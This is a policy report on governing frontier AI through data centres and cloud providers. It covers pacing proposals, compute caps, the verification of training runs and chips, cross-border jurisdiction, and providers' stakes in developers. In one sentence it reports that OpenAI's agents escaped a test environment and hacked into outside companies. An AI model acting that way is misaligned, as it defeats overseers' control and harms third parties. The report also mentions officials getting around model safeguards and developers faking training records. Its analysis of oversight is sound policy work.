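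On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In the meantime, military contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere.

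### Limiting political misuse

Officials who could order a cloud provider to drop a developer might use that power against companies they dislike. If Judge Lin read the evidence correctly, the Anthropic dispute makes this objection hard to dismiss. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The courts restrained the government somewhat, but several agencies had cut Anthropic off before any judge saw the case. The big cloud companies had lawyers who could read the designation narrowly, while a smaller provider might have dropped the customer.

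Narrow statutory grounds for a cut-off would probably help most. "Supply-chain risk" depends on a prediction about what a company might do, and judges tend to defer to officials on such predictions. A law could instead allow a cut-off when a developer trains above a compute threshold without making a required report, or refuses an inspection. A court can check facts like these, partly from the provider's own records. But a short list of grounds may leave out a danger nobody foresaw.

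Advance notice also makes mistakes less likely. According to Judge Lin, the government must normally tell a company what it plans to do, disclose the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply, unless it can show a specific need for urgency. The Pentagon's main memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. With notice, the company could have shown that this was technically impossible. Similarly, a developer might explain why a monitoring program had misclassified another job as a training run.

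Ordinary court review may be too slow for training runs. Judge Lin's temporary order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the appeals court took 200 days to rule. A run of 10^26 operations may last only a month, or about two days at the largest sites. The run could finish before a full hearing, but stopping it first could leave an innocent developer idle for months.

In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A cutoff order with the same time limit would cost a developer with 100,000 H100s up to $92 million in idle chips, so a fair law might compensate developers when the government turns out to be wrong.

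Graduated steps would reduce that harm. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and a law on compute could have a similar test. A provider might have to ask for an explanation first, and close the account only if milder steps failed. But each warning gives a dishonest customer time to copy its model and leave, as Unit 8200 seems to have done with its data. In the most serious cases, the provider might first have to temporarily block large transfers out of the data centre, with a judge reviewing the block within a day or two.

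## Could data centres be used to limit or slow frontier training?

When a provider cuts off one developer, the others keep training. Slowing frontier AI as a whole would require a rule that binds all developers. No American or European law contains such a rule yet, and even in the EU and California, a developer does not need permission to train a very large model. In 2026 the idea spread from draft treaties to a letter signed by AI company staff and, in December, to a bill in the California legislature.

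### Licences, caps and waiting periods

A licensing rule would require developers to get official approval before starting a training run above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could help enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include this kind of approval. The licensing authority could require good security or a plan for safety tests. But it would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

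A cap on operations avoids that judgement by forbidding every training run above a fixed size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, proposes banning larger systems worldwide. Like a reporting threshold, the cap would need regular revision.

A cap can also apply to how a developer divides its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company uses for "capabilities" work, which includes training stronger models and running experiments to improve them. The rest would go mainly to serving customers and safety research. In a blog post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

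A crude calculation gives a similar figure. In the plan's main example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities work, so the cap would cut that work to about a quarter of its previous level. If the company's total compute quadrupled in a year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, its compute for capabilities work would return to the old level by the end of that year, though it would be far below what it would have been without the cap. The cap would also not prevent large training runs, since 15 per cent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days.

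The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would have the government encourage companies to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing AI, but only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold.

Under a waiting period, a developer could sell a new model at once but would have to wait a set time before using it to help build the next one. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of compute used for frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would take effect in April 2027 for developers that spend over $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

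### The argument over pacing

People now usually call such measures "pacing", after *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

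A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a developer can pause by itself. The prisoner's dilemma is that each company might prefer everyone to slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind.

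Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for limits on the rate of progress and noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would let the government block any release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Under his proposal, developers could not use a much stronger model to help build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

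Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), a technology commentator. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effect of these steps on the date when AI fully automates AI research:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months |
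| 14 days for every improved model | About 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay to main training | 2 to 3 days |

The forecasts are very uncertain because nobody has observed this process. The last row is at least plausible, because a company that postpones one run can use the same chips for other research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost worthless because they are so short, and thinks development should stop.

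David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI "czar", opposes the whole approach. In September he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Amodei answers that the law should add to liability and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

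The objection about regulatory capture is strongest against licences, because officials who decide case by case can favour well-connected companies. A uniform cap leaves less room for favouritism, and SB 27 would not apply to a start-up that spent less than $1 billion a year. But a rule that slows everyone equally also tends to keep the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is currently winning it.

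Slowing American developers might also let China catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That depends on export controls holding. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would require an agreement with China. Each side would then have to check the other's data centres.

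### Six ways to check

| Check | What it proves | What the data centre's owner must provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a known site holds | Serial numbers, access, power readings | Possible now |
| Declared workloads | Whether a developer's account adds up | Logs of every job and its chip-hours | Could start now, but weak against a determined cheat |
| Inspection of sampled chips | That the listed chips are there and intact | Entry, or delivery of servers to a neutral site | Possible now; more useful once chips keep logs |
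| Training records, partly re-run | That a declared run happened as described | Storage for the records and access to a trusted cluster | Still research |
| Signed reports from chips | What a chip did, without relying on its owner's word | New firmware or new chips | Years away for compute meters |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | A network connection, or inspections | Reportedly feasible, not yet required |

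An inspector would count the chips and read their identifiers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests then comparing the site's power use with what the declared chips should need. If 10,000 H100s and their supporting equipment should draw about 10 megawatts, a reading of 13 megawatts might mean 3,000 undeclared chips or just poor cooling.

Hidden sites are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size, with nearly 10,000 H100s, would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. Satellites would thus give inspectors a good chance of finding a site before it finished such a run. If the training limit were 10^25 operations, inspectors would have only about a month.

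For declared workloads, Dean and Larsen want developers to log each job's chip-hours, purpose and user. An AI system and human staff would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. A cloud provider could confirm the total from its billing records and use workload classification to check whether some of the labels were plausible.

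Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand serious cheating. With extra measures, they think they could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, the error at OpenAI in December 2025 would have been about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. Such an audit could show that a company had broadly changed its priorities, but could not rule out a single forbidden run.

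Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods need the same accounts, because a developer could otherwise use the new model on machines that nobody monitors. A cloud provider could do little to help, because a model writing code for a paying customer looks the same from outside as one writing code for the developer's own researchers. Amodei would therefore place independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's.

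### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that combines several of these checks. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) It would work like this:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact data could produce.
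2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including its settings, the order of its data and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes.
4. The developer produces the training record that accounts for each hash. On a cluster that both sides trust, they repeat a few stretches of training between saved copies and compare the results.
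5. If the results match, they check the record against the rules, such as a cap on operations or a ban on certain data.

The inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spreads a run of 10^26 operations over a year. To catch it with 90 per cent probability, Shavit's formula works out as follows:

- chips needed at full speed: 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 86,400 × 365) ≈ 3,170, or 3.2 per cent of the company's chips
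- chance that such a chip saved a hash in the past 30 days: 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95 per cent
- chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence: 0.032 × 0.95 ≈ 3 per cent
- chips to inspect in a year: log(1 − 0.9) ÷ log(1 − 0.03) ≈ 75

Checking seventy-five chips a year would take very little work. A shorter run would use more chips at once, which roughly offsets the shorter time available to catch it. The calculation covers only runs that continue to about twice the limit, because a hash saved before a run crosses the limit can't show that the run broke it.

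Re-running part of the training would also be affordable. If an inspector repeated 1 per cent of a run that cost $190 million, the computing would cost about $1.9 million. If the developer had faked 30 per cent of the record, ten randomly chosen stretches would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one fake.

That assumes the inspector can recognise a fake, which is the main unsolved problem. Two honest runs of the same training diverge because of small hardware effects, so the inspector has to accept approximate matches. Researchers have exploited this to get false records past earlier checks. Faking would be harder if a developer committed to its data in advance, but it can't do this fully in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other scientific computing on the chip, so some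 chips would need an exemption.

*OVIG* (2026) develops the replay method for a commercial setting, where a cloud provider trains a model for a customer and a committee repeats random parts of the run before the provider gets paid. The customer publishes the task in full, and the committee is checking for cheating by the provider. A regulator would more often suspect the customer, who would want to keep the details secret and might be willing to use extra compute to produce a convincing fake.

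### Chips that report on themselves

A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total would make much of this unnecessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The first adapts the performance counters that chips already have. It is the cheapest but the easiest to defeat, because engineers made those counters to find faults. The second spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The third puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, though this could reduce its speed.

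Nobody has built a working meter that a determined owner couldn't defeat. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years for the new chips to spread. The estimate for spread may be pessimistic. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips sold before the new ones arrived would make up only a ninth of the total after two years.

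Location checks are closer to use. In one method, a server sends a chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to northern China, but not what it was computing.

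The Chip Security Act would require such safeguards on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

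In November Congress was considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement and let it choose between location signals, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The bill also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would help against smuggling but would not provide an inventory of American data centres, where much frontier training takes place.

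### How many owners and sites

At the end of 2025, seven companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and what is now SpaceX) owned most of the chips that the five largest Western developers used. A regulator enforcing a cap on those developers could begin with the seven companies' records.

Proving that nobody else is training a forbidden model is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners, but the sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. If each H100-equivalent needs a kilowatt, the whole stock could fill at most about 2,000 sites of 10 megawatts. Because the largest sites use a hundred times as much power, the true number above 10 megawatts must be much smaller, and inspectors could probably visit them all.

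Ownership matters less once states distrust each other's companies. An American regulator can rely partly on Amazon's records, because Amazon would risk penalties for lying. China would not have that assurance about Amazon, nor would the United States have it about Alibaba. A government might also order several companies to hide parts of one training run among their ordinary work. Inspectors would then have to treat all the chips in the country, or the world, as if a single suspect owned them.

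Shavit's formula implies that catching a training run of 10^26 operations anywhere in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would take about 15,300 chip inspections a year. He assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so about 15 inspectors could do it. For runs of 10^25 operations and a somewhat larger stock, he estimated 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Staffing is evidently not the obstacle, but the estimates assume that every chip keeps accurate logs and that inspectors know where all the chips are.

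States would also have to trust the equipment used for checking. Chinese officials might suspect that a security processor designed in California has a hidden function, and American officials might suspect that Chinese engineers had altered it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, with equipment that does not require a processor both sides trust. This would produce evidence about known clusters but would not find hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends overlapping checks, some built into the chips and some outside them, so that a state would have to defeat several at once.

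The treaty proposals reflect this distrust. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only two include customer checks by cloud providers. Most also track new chips from the factory, which is easier than finding old ones because few companies make the processors and only three make their high-speed memory. The concentration of chip making may therefore be more useful to an international agreement than the concentration of ownership.

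*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, would require owners to switch off their chips if the other checks were not good enough. Inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. This needs no new technology, but it would also stop every harmless job on those machines.

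## Which governments hold this leverage?

Three kinds of government can claim authority over an AI data centre: the one whose territory it stands on, the one whose company owns or runs it, and any whose export laws cover its chips. For a data centre in Virginia, all three are usually the United States. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia or France is also subject to the host country's law, and the two governments may want different things.

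### Three claims on one data centre

Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre near Paris with 20,000 Nvidia chips and rents them to a French developer. French officials can inspect the building, and a French court can order Microsoft's local subsidiary to stop a job. If the subsidiary refused, the police could go in and switch off the power.

American officials can give orders to Microsoft's head office, though they can't enter the building. If the Treasury put the French developer on a sanctions list, Microsoft would have to stop serving it. The US government also has some authority over the chips, because Nvidia is an American company. BIS could require a licence for replacement chips, and its November 2026 rule already restricts which Chinese customers a foreign data centre may serve.

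These claims can conflict, for example if an American court demands records that contain Europeans' personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes such an order unenforceable in the EU unless an international agreement backs it, so Microsoft might break European law by complying or American law by refusing. The EU also has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it would not protect the French developer unless the EU extended it.

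*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a government's control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments, as well as on its legal claim. A company facing conflicting demands from two governments would probably obey the one that could hurt it more, which for Microsoft is usually the US government.

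### The CLOUD Act

Much of the foreign distrust of American providers concerns the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they possess or control, wherever they store it. Investigators generally still need a judge's warrant to read a customer's files. In 2013, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won in an appeals court. Congress settled the question by passing the act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

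In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that no such transfer had happened so far.

A model's parameters are stored data, so American investigators could in principle use the CLOUD Act to demand the files of a European developer's unreleased model. Encryption offers some protection, because the Act does not require a provider to decrypt files it cannot read. The Act gives officials no power to stop a training run or close an account. Sanctions and export controls pose a greater risk of cutting off a developer's access.

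The Act also lets the United States make agreements that allow other countries' police to send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. A similar agreement on compute could let a French regulator ask Microsoft for records of a large training run in Ohio, which would make American jurisdiction useful to other governments.

### A census of cloud regions

A government has territorial authority over AI compute only if there are data centres on its soil. To find out which countries had them, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud providers in October 2023 for *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). The providers were three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Their customers choose a "cloud region", a group of linked data centres near a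 named city, and can see which chips it offers.

The researchers recorded whether each region offered Nvidia's V100 (from 2017), A100 (from 2020) or H100. They classed the A100 and H100 as suitable for developing advanced models and the V100 as more suitable for running them. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, had at least one of these chips.

| Group | Best chips on offer | Countries | What the government could do |
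|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China and the "Compute North" | A100 or H100 | 17, including France, Japan and India | Set conditions for training |
| "Compute South" | V100 | 13, including Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland | Decide which models run locally |
| "Compute Desert" | None | All others, including Norway, the United Arab Emirates and every lower-income country | Rely on wealth or diplomacy, if it has them |

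Only nine cloud regions offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 versus 22), but most of China's had nothing better than V100s.

The census shows which types of chip a region has but not how many, so a region with 50 chips counts as much as one with 50,000. Providers keep the numbers secret, and none of the ten experts interviewed would or could supply them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, although the census count makes China look equal to America. The census also left out Google's TPUs and private sites. It is therefore better evidence of which countries have no AI compute than of how much the others have.

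Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Compute North countries could require audits of data and algorithms before training starts. But their interviews indicate that developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without much loss of performance, so a French audit rule might only move the training to Texas. Running a model is harder to move, because users of a service such as a voice assistant notice the delay if the server is far away. Rules on running models may therefore be harder to avoid, though a data centre in a neighbouring country is often close enough.

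A country can also regulate data centres without having advanced chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention that Norway requires operators to register and describe their facilities' capabilities and workloads, although the census found no AI chips in the country's one cloud region.

### Who owns the data centres abroad

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They added three European providers to the six in their earlier study. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips for training and nine had only chips for running models. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had domestically owned data centres on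 their own territory. Counting small local providers might add a few countries to that list. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so even some of these countries depended on a foreign supplier.

Richardson and colleagues searched public sources on 193 countries and listed 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some only planned, worth about $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, because they tended to run the more expensive ones. Their share by value was 56 per cent for projects described as AI-related. The researchers could identify domestic operators for only 11 per cent of the total value.

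They combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States:

- capacity in the United States: 54 per cent
- capacity abroad with American operators: 46 per cent × 0.48 ≈ 22 per cent
- total within reach of American law: about 76 per cent

The result could easily be off by ten points. The researchers found no operator for 36 per cent of the foreign value. If American companies run the same share of that as of the rest, the total rises to about 88 per cent. But there is little public information about data centres in China, and including more of them would lower the total. The list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents space to companies that bring their own machines and so has less control over the chips than Amazon does. Still, Epoch AI's separate estimate that five American companies own 71 per cent of AI compute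 suggests the figure is roughly right.

### Europe's sovereign clouds

The EU has strong territorial authority but few large providers of its own. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, reports that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there. Three foreign hyperscalers have over 70 per cent. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also wants to raise the European share of the cloud market to 30 per cent by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

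CADA would also make public bodies assess how much protection from foreign governments their cloud services need. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four levels of protection. The expected shares below come from Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a legal analysis, and from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank.

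| Level | Main condition | Could an American-owned provider qualify? | Expected share of public-sector use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines and data in the EU | Generally yes | About 70% |
| 2 | Safeguards against foreign access, shutdown and sanctions | Perhaps, if it separates its European business | About 20% |
| 3 | European control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Not while the CLOUD Act applies | About 9% |
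| 4 | European control without exceptions, including over software | No | About 1% |

An American provider at level 2 would have to show that its parent could not make it apply American sanctions that European law does not recognise. That would be a real change for customers like Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court prosecutor who lost his Microsoft email account. It is hard to see how a subsidiary could guarantee that independence if its engineers depended on software updates from Seattle. One alternative is a joint venture such as S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that works with Google.

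Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect CADA to preserve the status quo, partly because hyperscalers could still qualify at level 2. They also object that the levels cover software but exclude hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips, so the US government would lose its authority over the provider but keep its export controls on the chips. American industry has the opposite complaint, which Peters (2026) presents on behalf of a trade association for large technology companies in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) puts final adoption in late 2027.

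CADA's levels apply to public purchasing, so a private European developer could keep renting from Microsoft. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would do more to bring frontier training under European control. The Commission has proposed up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. If all five used Blackwell chips, they would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, close to what Anthropic was using in December 2025.

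### The Gulf and China

The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in the 2023 census, none of which had AI chips. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the Emirati and US governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, and American companies are to operate much of the computing power. That November, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, provided they met security and reporting requirements. With 35,000 of these chips, either company could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

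Deals that place American-operated AI chips in the United Arab Emirates divide authority that the United States would have held alone if the chips had stayed on its soil. The US government can set conditions through export licences and the American operators, but the Emirati government physically controls the site. In a serious dispute, the Emirati government could take over the buildings, and the machines would keep working for some time without new chips or American support.

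China's government has authority over both the territory and the main providers, and it wants Chinese chips as well. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly four fifths of the H100's peak speed. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A Chinese company can largely ignore that warning, but a Malaysian one that also buys from Nvidia cannot. The more of its own chips China makes, the less American export law can affect Chinese data centres.

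Chinese providers also give other countries an alternative to American ones. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries, several of them in Africa, where China was the only foreign superpower operating data centres, compared with 26 where the United States was. But a country that chooses Huawei over Amazon may only be exchanging one foreign government's influence for another's, because China's National Intelligence Law may apply to Chinese companies abroad.

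### Does American reach make oversight easier?

Richardson and colleagues suggest that authority over data centre operators may be America's second most powerful means of influencing AI abroad, after export controls, and it works on chips that are already installed. It is also practical, because Congress could pass one law covering a few companies and American courts could punish those that disobeyed. A treaty would need many governments to agree. The researchers add that the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with host countries.

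So far the United States has used its legal reach over cloud providers mainly for sanctions, criminal investigations and competition with China. It has no law that makes these providers oversee frontier training, so other countries face the risks of American jurisdiction but get little safety from it.

Events in June 2026 strengthened that worry. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. It called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s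 top models*). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July.

The episode is weaker evidence that Europe needs sovereign clouds than European officials suggested, because the order went to the developer. A French-owned data centre would not have kept Fable 5 running, though it could have run a French model of similar quality if one had existed. The episode does support the broader complaint that one government can withdraw a service from everyone without notice or any way for foreign users to object.

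*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that smaller states should pool enough compute to make their dependence on foreign providers reversible, because others can ignore a state's rules if it has nothing to fall back on. ICLE replies that complete independence from those providers is unrealistic for the services that matter most. Pooling seems the better aim, since a reserve only has to keep essential services running during a dispute.

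Countries have been slow to develop substitutes when distrust was their only reason. European providers' market share has not grown since 2022, despite years of talk about digital sovereignty. China, which the United States cut off from the best chips, has moved much faster. This suggests that the United States could keep its authority over providers despite considerable foreign resentment, as long as it seldom used that authority to deny service. Requiring reports of very large training runs, and sharing them with the host government, would give other countries less reason to leave American providers than another order like the one in June.

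## Can companies with a stake in AI developers police them?

A cloud provider that reported on OpenAI or Anthropic would often be reporting on a company it partly owns. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic. All three also build their own models and earn billions of dollars from the computing power that a regulator would want them to monitor.

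### Shares, purchases and loans

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the new company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later investors have presumably diluted that share. One is Amazon, which agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and so has money in two rival developers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. That was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, and more than the company made from Xbox.

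Anthropic had to detail its ties before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The holdings in the table come from *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026), which used a preliminary filing, so the final figures may differ slightly. The minimum purchases come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Provider | Share of Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum purchases |
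|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7 per cent | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | 14.7 per cent | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Smaller; it agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion |

SpaceX is a fourth big supplier, with deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic or help it pay for equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the potential financing at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

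Amazon and Google have little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint most of the board.

A shareholder without votes still loses money when the company's value falls. Fortune gives Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation as $965 billion. If bad news about a training run cut that by a tenth, a holder of 14.7 per cent would lose about $14 billion. Amazon's minimum income from Anthropic is around $11 billion a year, so its shares may give it a stronger reason to keep quiet about such news than that income does.

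### How the interests conflict

A provider's financial interest discourages some policing tasks more than others. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending whether or not it uses the capacity. A provider could therefore report a large training run without losing revenue in the short term. Refusing service would reduce its revenue, because Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers the capacity. A provider would probably be fairly willing to hand over billing records but very reluctant to close the account.

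Competition creates the opposite incentive. Google might want regulators to delay an Anthropic model that rivals Gemini, though it would also lose money on its Anthropic shares. SpaceX might likewise raise doubts about an Anthropic training run that it would not raise about its own.

The customer also has to worry about what the provider learns. In a filing that Forlini quotes, Anthropic warns that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. A know-your-customer scheme could make this worse, because if Anthropic answered honestly about what the chips were for, Google would learn when its next big model was coming. The developer would be safer sending its plans straight to the regulator, with the provider reporting only chip-hours and other measurements for comparison.

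Anthropic also depends on these companies for sales. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces, where the provider bills the customer and keeps a fee, produced about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer in that position may hesitate to complain about a provider that treats it unfairly. Partly to reduce its dependence, Anthropic is leasing chips and data centre space through its Anthropic Direct programme, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This should give its competitors less insight into its plans, but it would also leave less of its computing with conventional cloud providers that could check on it.

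Banks also report on customers who pay them, so earning fees from AI developers need not disqualify cloud providers from policing them. But American law generally limits a banking group to 5 per cent of a commercial company's voting shares, and cloud providers face no such limit.

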